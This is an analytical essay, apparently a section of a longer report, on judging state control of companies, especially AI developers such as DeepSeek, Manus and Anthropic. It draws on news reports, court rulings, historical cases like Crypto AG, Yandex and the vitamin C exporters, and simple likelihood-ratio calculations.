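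An outsider might find no government orders to G42 even if the state directed everything it did, because Sheikh Tahnoon acts for both the state and the company. For the same reason, looking for disagreements between the two would not help much. The best available evidence is how other governments deal with him. A CIA officer investigated G42's links with China and then spent months advising Sheikh Tahnoon on what the company had to change to win American trust, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Outlook India summarises. G42 removed Chinese technology from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relies on the same investigation.

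The episode is strong evidence that he could decide which suppliers G42 used. It is less clear whether he acted for the state, because G42 wanted American chips and investment, and a chairman with no government role might have made the same choice. Sheikh Tahnoon also has private business interests. Shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025, a company linked to him agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, according to the same investigation. The Trump administration later promised the UAE about 500,000 advanced chips a year, roughly a fifth of them for G42. The White House denied any conflict of interest. When one person holds both government and company roles, the state may serve the company's aims as well as the other way round.

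### Power to appoint and remove managers

A government that can choose a company's managers may not have to give them many instructions, because the managers know who can dismiss them. The Chinese party-state showed how far this power can go in November 2004, when it gave each of the country's three big telecoms companies a new head from one of the other two. The companies were competitors with shares listed abroad, and independent shareholders would hardly have agreed to this. Two of the three, China Mobile and China Telecom, now have money in DeepSeek, but the party's power over their managers does not automatically extend to DeepSeek's managers.

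A government may demand an executive's removal without having the power to remove them. The Obama administration had that power in practice at General Motors, because the company needed government money. In August 2025 President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past investments in China. Tan met Trump and kept his job, and later that month Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake. Trump either could not remove Tan or no longer wanted to after the meeting. The demand is weak evidence of power over appointments, though it may have helped the government negotiate the stake.

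At an AI developer, the appointments of the chief executive and the head of research would reveal the most about state control. The state's veto over the appointment of the chief censor at ByteDance's Chinese unit concerns a narrower part of the business. Dismissing a research director for refusing a military project would also be evidence of state direction, but dismissing one for fraud would not.

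### Passports and travel approval

In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff. NDTV and dev.ua's *Key engineers of China's DeepSeek AI have had their passports confiscated* repeated the story, which was based on three anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the authorities had ordered the restriction, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

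The most important missing fact is who gave the order, because a company has its own reasons to keep researchers at home if foreign competitors would like to hire them. The Information also reported that provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management. A company can normally decide whom to meet, so this screening would be better evidence of state involvement.

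Later reports attributed the travel limits to the state. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The agencies chose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) has the full story. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that some of these people's spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips.

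All the people who described these limits were anonymous. In May, DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Bloomberg's two stories may share sources, and neither included a written order. Still, two news organisations, more than a year apart, reported travel limits at DeepSeek. Some DeepSeek staff probably face them, but it is somewhat less certain that the state imposed them from the start.

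A regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 lets ministries stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may have endangered industrial or technological security. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives no maximum length for such a ban. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but they need not tell the person if doing so could affect national security. The regulation does not settle whether the government controls a particular company.

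The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read the regulation as forbidding an exit ban based only on someone's occupation or employer. They also distinguish a formal exit ban from an employer's custody of passports. If they are right, the approval system Bloomberg described must rest on another law or on informal pressure. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies the regulation only when there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Separate rules on foreign investment, in force since July, also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

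The United States has also limited where people may work. In October 2022 it barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Dutch equipment maker ASML then told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule gave the US government power over the work of some ASML staff, but not control of the company.

If Bloomberg is right, the Chinese state can decide whether certain researchers leave the country, whatever their employers want. That is direct evidence that the state controls their travel, but not that it controls what they build. The agencies apparently choose people from across the industry, so Bloomberg's reporting should raise estimates of the state's power over all the leading Chinese developers, not just DeepSeek.

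Travel limits can also make other government demands harder to refuse. A developer that dislikes a demand may be able to move its work abroad, but it can't credibly threaten to do so if its best researchers need permission to travel. The AI company Manus did relocate from China to Singapore, though the authorities later reportedly barred two of its founders from leaving China. Travel limits would weaken DeepSeek's position in the same way, even though its founder made his career in finance, not government. Nakasone spent decades in the American military, but there is no evidence that the US government can choose his successor on OpenAI's board.

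## What happened when company and government disagreed

Board seats, contracts and travel limits suggest what a government could make a company do. When the company and the government disagree, outsiders can sometimes see which one gets its way.

A company's obedience is weak evidence of government control when both sides want the same thing. DeepSeek and Beijing, for example, may both want DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. If DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's best chips at a good price and still chose Huawei's, government pressure would be the more likely explanation.

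Even in a real dispute, giving way is only weak evidence of state control, because independent companies also obey most lawful orders. Suppose 90% of state-controlled companies and 45% of independent ones give way to an unwelcome demand. Giving way then has a likelihood ratio of 2 (90% divided by 45%) and raises a 20% chance of control to 33%. (The ratio of 10 used earlier for costly reversals compared all companies, including those that never receive such a demand.) A refusal has a ratio of 0.18 (10% divided by 55%) and lowers the chance from 20% to about 4%, so on these figures outsiders learn more from a refusal than from compliance.

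Four questions help in comparing disputes:

1. What did the company want?
2. What did the government demand, and by what legal route?
3. What did the company do, and at what cost?
4. Could the company refuse in public or go to court?

Evidence of what the company wanted should date from before the dispute, since a company that lost may say it agreed all along. The legal basis for the government's action also matters, because a government that uses a published power against a company may have no comparable power over that company's research.

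### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 the company moved its legal home to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for a reported $2 billion or more. The founders had moved the company abroad and sold it before Beijing objected, so their wishes are fairly clear.

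In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. In April a different agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the foreign investment security review had prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The change could mean that officials chose the result first and the law afterwards, or that the two agencies were applying different laws to the same deal. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, decisions from this security review are final, so the companies could not appeal to a Chinese court.

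Meta could still defend the purchase in public, saying the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). But it obeyed the order, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, while Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 1 September Manus became independent again under its founders, after Tencent and other earlier shareholders reportedly bought it back for $2 billion (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026).

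Meta probably lost a lot of money by obeying. Manus's annualised revenue rose from $100 million at the time of the purchase to about $500 million by June, according to figures from The Information repeated in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Meta paid about 20 times annual revenue and sold at the same price, which was by then only about 4 times revenue. At the original multiple, Manus would have been worth $10 billion. Its real value was probably lower, since investors usually pay a smaller multiple as a young company grows, but the sale price still looks low.

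Beijing had some power over Meta, even though China blocks Meta's apps, because advertisers based in China supplied about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Beijing may also have had power over the founders, two of whom reportedly could not leave China. When reporters asked about this in March, a foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know of any travel ban, according to a Caixin headline. If the ban was real, outsiders cannot tell whether the formal order would have been enough without it.

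Manus's own losses are harder to assess. It lost Meta's backing and deleted data that some users had generated since the purchase, but its founders were back in charge, and in October it announced more than $500 million in new funding. The state did not take the company over. The plan reported in July would make Tencent the largest shareholder without giving it control, and keep Manus in Singapore, according to DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*, which cites the Financial Times.

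The Manus case shows that the Chinese government could decide who owned an AI company that had already left China. It is much weaker evidence that the government controlled the company's research. The United States has a similar power over foreign purchases, which it used in 2019 to make the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr. The sale did not give American officials control over how Grindr worked.

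According to AsiaOne, Manus has reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a Hong Kong listing. Such a listing would not necessarily show obedience to the state, because Manus has a good commercial reason to list there now that the state has blocked its sale to an American buyer.

### Talks on foreign access to Chinese models

In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) about limiting foreign access to their models. The talks are evidence that officials were interested in limits, but not that the companies objected or that anyone overruled them. A company can attend talks without receiving an order, and may use them to lobby against one.

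The three companies probably had different interests. Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, so outsiders could use it only through a service. ByteDance had also kept its main Doubao models closed. Z.ai had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of GLM-4.5, so anyone could run a copy. A ban on publishing weights would have required a bigger change from Z.ai than from ByteDance. A ban on serving foreign customers would have cost each company whatever it earned from them.

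For this reason, a closed release after the talks is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer would close its next model 90% of the time if officials told it to, and 50% of the time otherwise, for commercial reasons. A closed release would then be 1.8 times as likely with an instruction as without one, which would raise a 50% chance of an instruction to only 64%. If Z.ai cancelled an open release it had already announced, that would be stronger evidence of an instruction.

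Chinese companies have reason to take even an informal request seriously. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulation in China. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have been the largest in the world. Ant later reorganised under closer supervision, and Ma gave up control in January 2023. Other lenders had funded about 98% of the loans Ant arranged, leaving Ant with little of the risk, so the regulators also had an ordinary reason to intervene.

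The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the CAC, China's internet regulator, had urged it to wait. Within days the CAC opened a security review and ordered app stores in China to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan. If the reports are right, Didi could ignore an informal request but could not withstand the penalties that followed. Both cases are good evidence of the Chinese state's power over where and how the country's large companies list their shares, but neither involved a dispute over AI research.

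### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Outsiders know much more about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the company sued and the two sides' emails became part of the court record. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

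Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The company had put its wishes and reasons in writing before the government threatened it.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the two threats were inconsistent, because using the act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label would imply that it was a danger.

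Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon later formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

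Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but the company says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A large loss helped the company's legal case, but a figure well above $200 million is plausible because Hegseth's announcement also threatened Anthropic's sales to thousands of military contractors. The government's lawyers conceded in court that those contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as Wiley Rein reports. But after one of the later rulings, lawyers suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

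### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because the laws provide different routes for review. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The disputed restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon gave the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

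The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the Section 4713 designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, but called the questions "novel and difficult" in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). At the hearing in May, a government lawyer said that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and might build in limits the military did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not change its models without the military's permission, and that the Pentagon could choose not to buy them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

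On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

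The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts under Section 4713, but Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on doing business with contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026).

The courts disagreed about the government's motive, but an outsider can judge whether the government controls Anthropic without settling that question. On either court's account, the government demanded a change, Anthropic refused, and it kept refusing after the government punished it. This is strong evidence that the government did not control the terms on which Anthropic sold its models to the military. It is weaker evidence about government control in other areas. For example, June's export controls on two of Anthropic's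 models show that the government had some power over where the company could offer them.

Access to the courts probably reduced the expected loss from refusing. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that a court will quickly suspend a $1 billion penalty, its expected loss is about $200 million, which is less than a $300 million penalty that no court can suspend. Manus and Meta could not appeal the decision they faced, so their obedience and Anthropic's refusal partly reflect the legal systems they were in.

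| Dispute | Government's demand | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2026 | Undo the sale to Meta | Meta and Manus obeyed | State power over the company's ownership |
| Talks on model access, 2026 | Reportedly, limits on foreign access | No documented refusal | Official interest in limits |
| Ant Group, 2020–23 | Closer financial supervision | Ant reorganised | State power over its listing and structure |
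| Didi, 2021–22 | Reportedly, a delayed listing; then a security review | Didi listed, then left New York | State power to punish a company that ignores a request |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Drop two limits on military use | Anthropic refused and lost business | No state control over those terms |

### Staged refusals

A company and a government could agree to stage a public dispute. The company would look independent to foreign customers, and the government could keep using its products in secret. To guard against this, an observer should look for losses that neither side would have chosen and that someone other than the company has confirmed.

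Anthropic and the government kept talking after the designation, including about work with the company's newer Mythos model. Ordinary bargaining explains these talks better than a staged dispute does. Officials can value a model while objecting to the terms of sale, and Anthropic had good reason to seek a settlement. Staging the dispute would also have required both sides to deceive judges in two courts for months, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

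A refusal can be useful evidence even if some refusals are staged. In the illustration above, 10% of controlled companies and 55% of independent ones refuse. If another 10% of controlled companies staged a refusal, the ratio of the first rate to the second would rise from 0.18 to 0.36. A refusal would then lower a 20% chance of control to about 8%, instead of about 4%.

### Punishment without control

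Governments often punish companies they do not control. The European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software, and Google remained independent. Ant, Didi and Anthropic also suffered heavy penalties, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to control.

A better test is whether the company changed its conduct on the disputed point. Ant and Didi did, but Anthropic had not dropped its two restrictions. Timing also matters, since a company may hold out for months before giving in. If Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms next year because it could no longer bear the losses, that would be evidence of government control over those terms. If it dropped the restrictions because its models had become reliable enough for the work, that would be little evidence of control.

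### Disputes that never become public

Most companies that intend to obey have no reason to announce that they disagreed. Suppose a government makes 100 unwelcome demands and companies comply with 95 of them in private. The other five disputes become public, and the company refuses in four of them. Someone who counts only public disputes would find that companies refuse 80% of the time, when the true figure is 4%.

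According to Lin's order, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Some may have had no objection to the terms, but others could easily have objected and kept quiet because they expected to lose.

Punishing one company can also deter others from disputes. Lin found that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the appeals court's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. Fewer public disputes between American companies and the government in 2027 may therefore mean either that the companies agree with the government more often or that they fear it more.

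Researchers could look for signs that companies give way to the government in advance by comparing their plans before and after a well-known punishment. In China, they could count how many AI start-ups tried to move abroad or sell to American buyers before and after April 2026, when Beijing blocked the Manus deal. A sharp fall would suggest that founders were giving way. American limits on investment in Chinese AI could also reduce sales to American buyers, so researchers would need to check whether sales to buyers in other countries fell as well.

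## Past cases in which the state's role became known

Outsiders seldom learn whether they judged a company correctly. In a few cases, though, leaks, lawsuits or former staff later revealed what a state did, and these cases can show which signals would have led to the right judgment. Crypto AG in Switzerland, Yandex in Russia and a group of Chinese vitamin C makers are useful examples because the evidence came out in a different way in each case.

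### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. It had customers in more than 100 countries, and many of these customers trusted it because it was a private company in a neutral state. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement to run the company together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The agencies used it to sell machines with hidden weaknesses and read the customers' messages.

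Ownership records would not have revealed the agencies' role. The agencies used shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates. An analyst calculating look-through ownership would not have found a named owner. The missing name was only a weak warning sign, because many ordinary family firms also used bearer shares.

Some of the company's own staff came much closer to the truth:

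- Peter Frutiger, an engineer, suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. In 1977 it dismissed him after he had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines.
- Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined in 1978, helped design a much stronger machine. Managers stopped production after about 50 units.
- Hans Bühler, a salesman, spent nine months in an Iranian prison in 1992 on suspicion of spying. The company paid about $1 million for his release, then dismissed him. He began to ask publicly whom he had been working for.

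The halted machine was probably the most informative signal. A company that sells secrecy normally wants to make the strongest product it can, so stopping one suggests that it was putting someone else's wishes first. But only insiders knew about it at the time, and a manager could have given an innocent reason, such as cost.

Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, after Bühler had spoken out, and found no proof. Yet Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that the CIA was behind the company, according to Swissinfo's account of a later parliamentary inquiry. The police's failure to find proof was therefore only weak evidence that the company was independent, as is a failed search for written orders in a secretive country.

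Customers were not much better at interpreting the evidence. Several governments suspended their contracts after Bühler's arrest, but Iran, which had imprisoned him, soon resumed buying the machines. In December 1995 The Baltimore Sun published a long investigation into the rigging, and the company denied the allegations.

The full story came out in February 2020, when *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) described the operation in The Washington Post, which had worked with German and Swiss broadcasters. The reporters had an internal CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008, but Gizmodo noted that they did not explain how they had obtained them. The BND had left the partnership in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA had sold the company's assets in 2018, according to The Daily Beast.

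In Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "It's not new news". One of his readers replied that people had known about the rigging but not about the ownership. Both were right, because good public evidence that an intelligence service had influenced the machines' design existed by 1995, but proof of who owned the company took another 25 years. The evidence available in 1995 was enough reason for a government to stop using the machines.

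The case also shows that a sincere denial can be weak evidence of independence. Most employees apparently did not know who owned the company, so they could honestly have told a customer that it was independent. The chairman of the business that bought Crypto AG's brand and international operations in 2018 said he also learned of the CIA's role from the press, according to Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020). If so, even a buyer with access to the company's books missed it. The Swiss government said it had heard nothing until late 2019. SecurityWeek reported that the parliamentary inquiry still held the government partly responsible because the company had exported vulnerable machines for years.

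### Yandex

Yandex ran Russia's most popular search engine and later developed the YandexGPT models. Its Dutch parent company sold shares on the Nasdaq exchange from 2011, so it had to tell investors about the Russian state's special rights.

In 2009 the state-controlled bank Sberbank bought a golden share in Yandex for one euro. The share let the bank stop any single buyer from acquiring more than 25% of the company, but gave it no comparable right over search results or research. An outsider could have correctly concluded that the Russian state had a formal say in who owned Yandex but not in how it ran its products.

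In July 2019 a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%, and in October Yandex's share price fell sharply because of the bill. The next month Yandex announced that a new Public Interest Foundation would take over the golden share. Universities, business groups and Yandex's managers would all have seats on the foundation's board. The foundation could

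- block a shareholder from acquiring 10% or more of the company
- veto transfers of important intellectual property or of Russian users' personal data to foreigners
- nominate two of the parent company's twelve directors
- temporarily replace the head of the Russian subsidiary in certain circumstances

The share price recovered some of its losses, and the member of parliament withdrew the bill. Investors apparently saw the foundation as a compromise that left the founder, Arkady Volozh, in charge. More significantly, the bill had been enough to pressure Yandex into a major and publicly visible concession, a change to its governance.

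The state could influence news on Yandex without the golden share. From January 2017, Russian law made large news aggregators responsible for false stories unless the stories came from registered media outlets. Yandex then limited which sources could appear in its list of top stories. It said an algorithm chose those stories without human editors. That may well have been true, but it was poor reassurance, because the algorithm could choose only from sources whose stories Yandex was not legally responsible for.

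After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex News, publicly accused Yandex of helping to hide the war from Russians. The news site Meduza later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Kremlin had approved a short list of outlets for Yandex's front page. If that is right, officials went beyond the published law by giving one company informal directions. Gershenzon's accusation lends the report some support but does not confirm that the list existed.

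Some evidence had seemed reassuring. In 2019 the Russian business newspaper RBC reported that Yandex had not handed over encryption keys that the FSB, the security service, had demanded under Russia's access laws. But a company may resist the state on one matter and give way on another, so even if Yandex was withholding the keys at that time, this did not prove that its news service was independent.

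Yandex sold its news service to VK, a company with state-linked owners, in September 2022. In February 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company agreed to sell the rest of the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, then about $5 billion, to a group of Russian buyers. They included Yandex managers and a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. Russian rules required a discount of at least half on such sales, and the government had to approve the deal. The sale closed that July.

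The discount is strong evidence that the state had power over the terms on which foreign owners could leave. It is weaker evidence that the state wanted this sale, because the Dutch parent had its own reasons to sell. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares, and the European Union had imposed sanctions on Volozh, which it lifted in March 2024. The business's new owners are mostly private on paper, and people can now learn less about the state's influence from its share register than they could from the Nasdaq filings.

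### The vitamin C exporters

In January 2005 American buyers sued four Chinese companies for fixing the export price of vitamin C. They had over 60% of the world market. The companies admitted the price-fixing but said that the Chinese government had compelled it. In 2006 China's commerce ministry told the court the same thing, which was the first time the Chinese government had officially appeared in an American court. The main question in the case was therefore whether to believe the government's claim that it had directed the companies.

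Hebei Welcome, one of the four exporters, was not nominally private, because its parent was a state-owned group. But the judges could not tell from ownership who had decided the prices, so they had to look at the rules and at what the companies did.

Under a 2002 rule, each export contract needed a seal from a chamber of commerce that the ministry supervised. The chamber was to give the seal only if the price was at or above an agreed minimum, which the exporters put at $3.35 a kilogram. But China had told the World Trade Organization that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C from January 2002. Animal Science Products' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022) points out that the chamber's website said the manufacturers had limited exports "without any government intervention".

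Cogan (2011), in *In Re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*, compared the ministry's account with internal company records disclosed in the lawsuit. In June 2003 the manufacturers agreed on a floor of $9.20 a kilogram. Within weeks all of them were quoting less, and nobody punished them. In May 2004 one manufacturer, Weisheng, refused to join a planned production stoppage, and the plan collapsed. Employees testified that the chamber had then penalised Weisheng and forced it to agree to a new stoppage. Cogan did not believe them, because no document supported their testimony and, according to a report from the time, Weisheng had proposed the new stoppage itself after problems with its production line.

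Cogan also observed that a government has little need to compel companies to do what makes them the most money. He called the ministry's claim a "post-hoc attempt to shield defendants' conduct from antitrust scrutiny". The companies seem to have seen the benefit of the claim. In November 2005, an executive at another manufacturer wrote in an email that if the companies lost the case, "the government would take the foremost part of responsibility".

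In 2013 a jury found against Hebei Welcome and its parent, which led to a judgment of about $148 million. The federal appeals court in New York overturned the judgment in 2016, holding that American judges had to accept a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. Under its rule, which Clarke (2018) summed up as "Respect but Verify" in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*, courts owe such statements respectful consideration but need not treat them as conclusive.

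In *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then reconsidered the evidence and again ruled for the exporters, by two votes to one. The majority held that Chinese rules, taken at face value, required the exporters to coordinate prices. It did not ask how severely the government would have punished a company that refused, and it thought the patchy enforcement was largely irrelevant. The court therefore decided what Chinese law required, not whether officials made the companies fix prices against their will. *Divined Comity*, a 2023 law journal article, says the ruling sets a "grave precedent" for American victims of foreign cartels.

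Judge Richard Wesley dissented. He thought the companies could have obeyed both countries' laws by leaving the chamber's vitamin C committee, as its 2002 charter allowed, and setting their own prices above the minimum. An executive had testified that once a price was above $3.35, "they don't care". The majority also accepted that the seals seemed to enforce only the minimum.

The evidence supports the claim that the state backed the minimum price. It gives much less support to the claim that the state compelled the higher prices, though officials welcomed them. In 2003 Qiao Haili, the official who ran the vitamin C committee, asked the ministry for stronger legal authority so that the rules would not bind only "honest fellows". He may have understated his powers to get more, but he was writing before the lawsuit, when he had no reason to help the companies avoid damages.

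### Why a government might claim control

A government can have reasons to claim control of a company as well as to deny it. China's commerce ministry had a reason to claim control, because the claim could save Chinese exporters about $148 million. China had the opposite incentive at the World Trade Organization, where it wanted to show that it was opening its economy. The appeals court's majority thought China might have exaggerated both there and in court.

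Such statements may be weak evidence, as a calculation with likelihood ratios shows. Suppose there is a 90% chance the ministry would say in court that it had compelled the exporters if it had, and a 60% chance if it had not, for a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance China would tell the WTO it had given up control if compulsion continued, and a 95% chance if compulsion had ended, for a ratio of 0.84. If the two statements are independent, their combined ratio is about 1.26, which raises a 50% chance of compulsion to only 56%.

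A statement is better evidence when it hurts the government making it. The ministry's lawyer conceded in court that the ministry "really didn't care" what profit margins the companies chose, which weakened its claim that it had compelled the higher prices. In a separate WTO dispute over raw materials, admitting that the state required minimum prices could have hurt China. According to Cogan, China argued that its measures had expired or were lawful, but did not deny that they had imposed minimum prices. This is fairly good evidence that minimum prices existed for those materials, but not that they existed for vitamin C.

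Conflict of Laws' *Much awaited US Supreme Court decision has been rendered* (2018) quotes the other factors the Court listed: how clear and well supported the statement is, its purpose, the authority of the official who makes it, and whether it fits the government's earlier statements. The ministry had strong authority as China's highest body for regulating foreign trade. Its 2009 statement was less well supported, because it cited no specific rule that compelled the exporters.

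An AI developer could benefit from the same kind of claim. If a foreign rival sued the developer for copying a model, the developer's government might say it had ordered the copying, to try to get the suit dismissed. But if the rival's government accused the state of breaking international law, the same officials would have good reason to deny giving any order, because an order could make the copying the state's own act. Before relying on an official statement, an analyst should therefore work out what the government would gain or lose from each possible answer.

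### Which signals worked

In the table, a hit is a signal that pointed to the state's actual role, and a miss is a check that would have found nothing even though the state was involved. False reassurance is evidence that made the company look more independent than it was. For the vitamin C exporters, the state's role means only its backing for the minimum price, because judges still disagreed about the rest of its role.

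| Signal | Crypto AG | Yandex | Vitamin C exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Miss: shell companies hid the owners | Hit: golden share was public | Little use: did not show who set prices |
| Published rules | Miss: no rule revealed the arrangement | Hit: 2017 news law | Hit: 2002 rule on seals |
| Staff accounts | Hit: engineers and a salesman | Hit, but late: former head of news | Mixed: some testimony conflicted with documents |
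| Costly or puzzling conduct | Hit: stronger machine halted | Hit: governance rewritten under pressure | Little use: price-fixing was profitable |
| Official inquiries | False reassurance: police found no proof | No comparable inquiry | Mixed: judges disagreed |
| Statements by the company or state | False reassurance: company's denials | False reassurance: "automatic" news selection | False reassurance: China's statement to the WTO |
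| Resistance or disobedience | None known from management | False reassurance: reported refusal of keys | False reassurance: some sales below the minimum |

Ownership records worked best where the state had no need to hide its role. Someone relying on them would have been right about who owned Yandex but wrong about Crypto AG, the only company in the three cases that a state secretly owned. Staff accounts helped in both cases, but Gershenzon spoke out only after he had left Yandex, and Crypto AG's engineers did not know who owned the company.

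The signs that correctly pointed to state control also look clearer in hindsight. Independent companies dismiss engineers and cancel good products every year, and people forget because no scandal follows. An analyst who knew in 1978 only that Crypto AG had dismissed Frutiger would have had little reason to suspect the CIA.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Known cases of state control are not a random sample of all cases. Suppose states secretly control 20 companies, and staff raise suspicions at 10 of them. If 8 of those 10 cases become public, but only 1 of the other 10 does, then staff raised suspicions in 89% of known cases (8 of 9) but only 50% of all cases. Staff accounts would look much more reliable than they are because they helped to expose the cases.

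Known cases also don't show how often suspicions are wrong. Suppose staff at 5% of 1,000 independent companies wrongly suspect a secret state owner, while staff at 10 other companies rightly suspect one. Only 10 of the 60 suspicions, or one in six, would be correct, even though suspicion looked like a reliable sign of state ownership among the exposed companies.

Even a random sample of three companies would be far too small, because a signal that appears in only 37% of controlled companies would appear in all three about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The companies here also differ in country, period and kind of state involvement, so the total number of hits in the table has no clear meaning.

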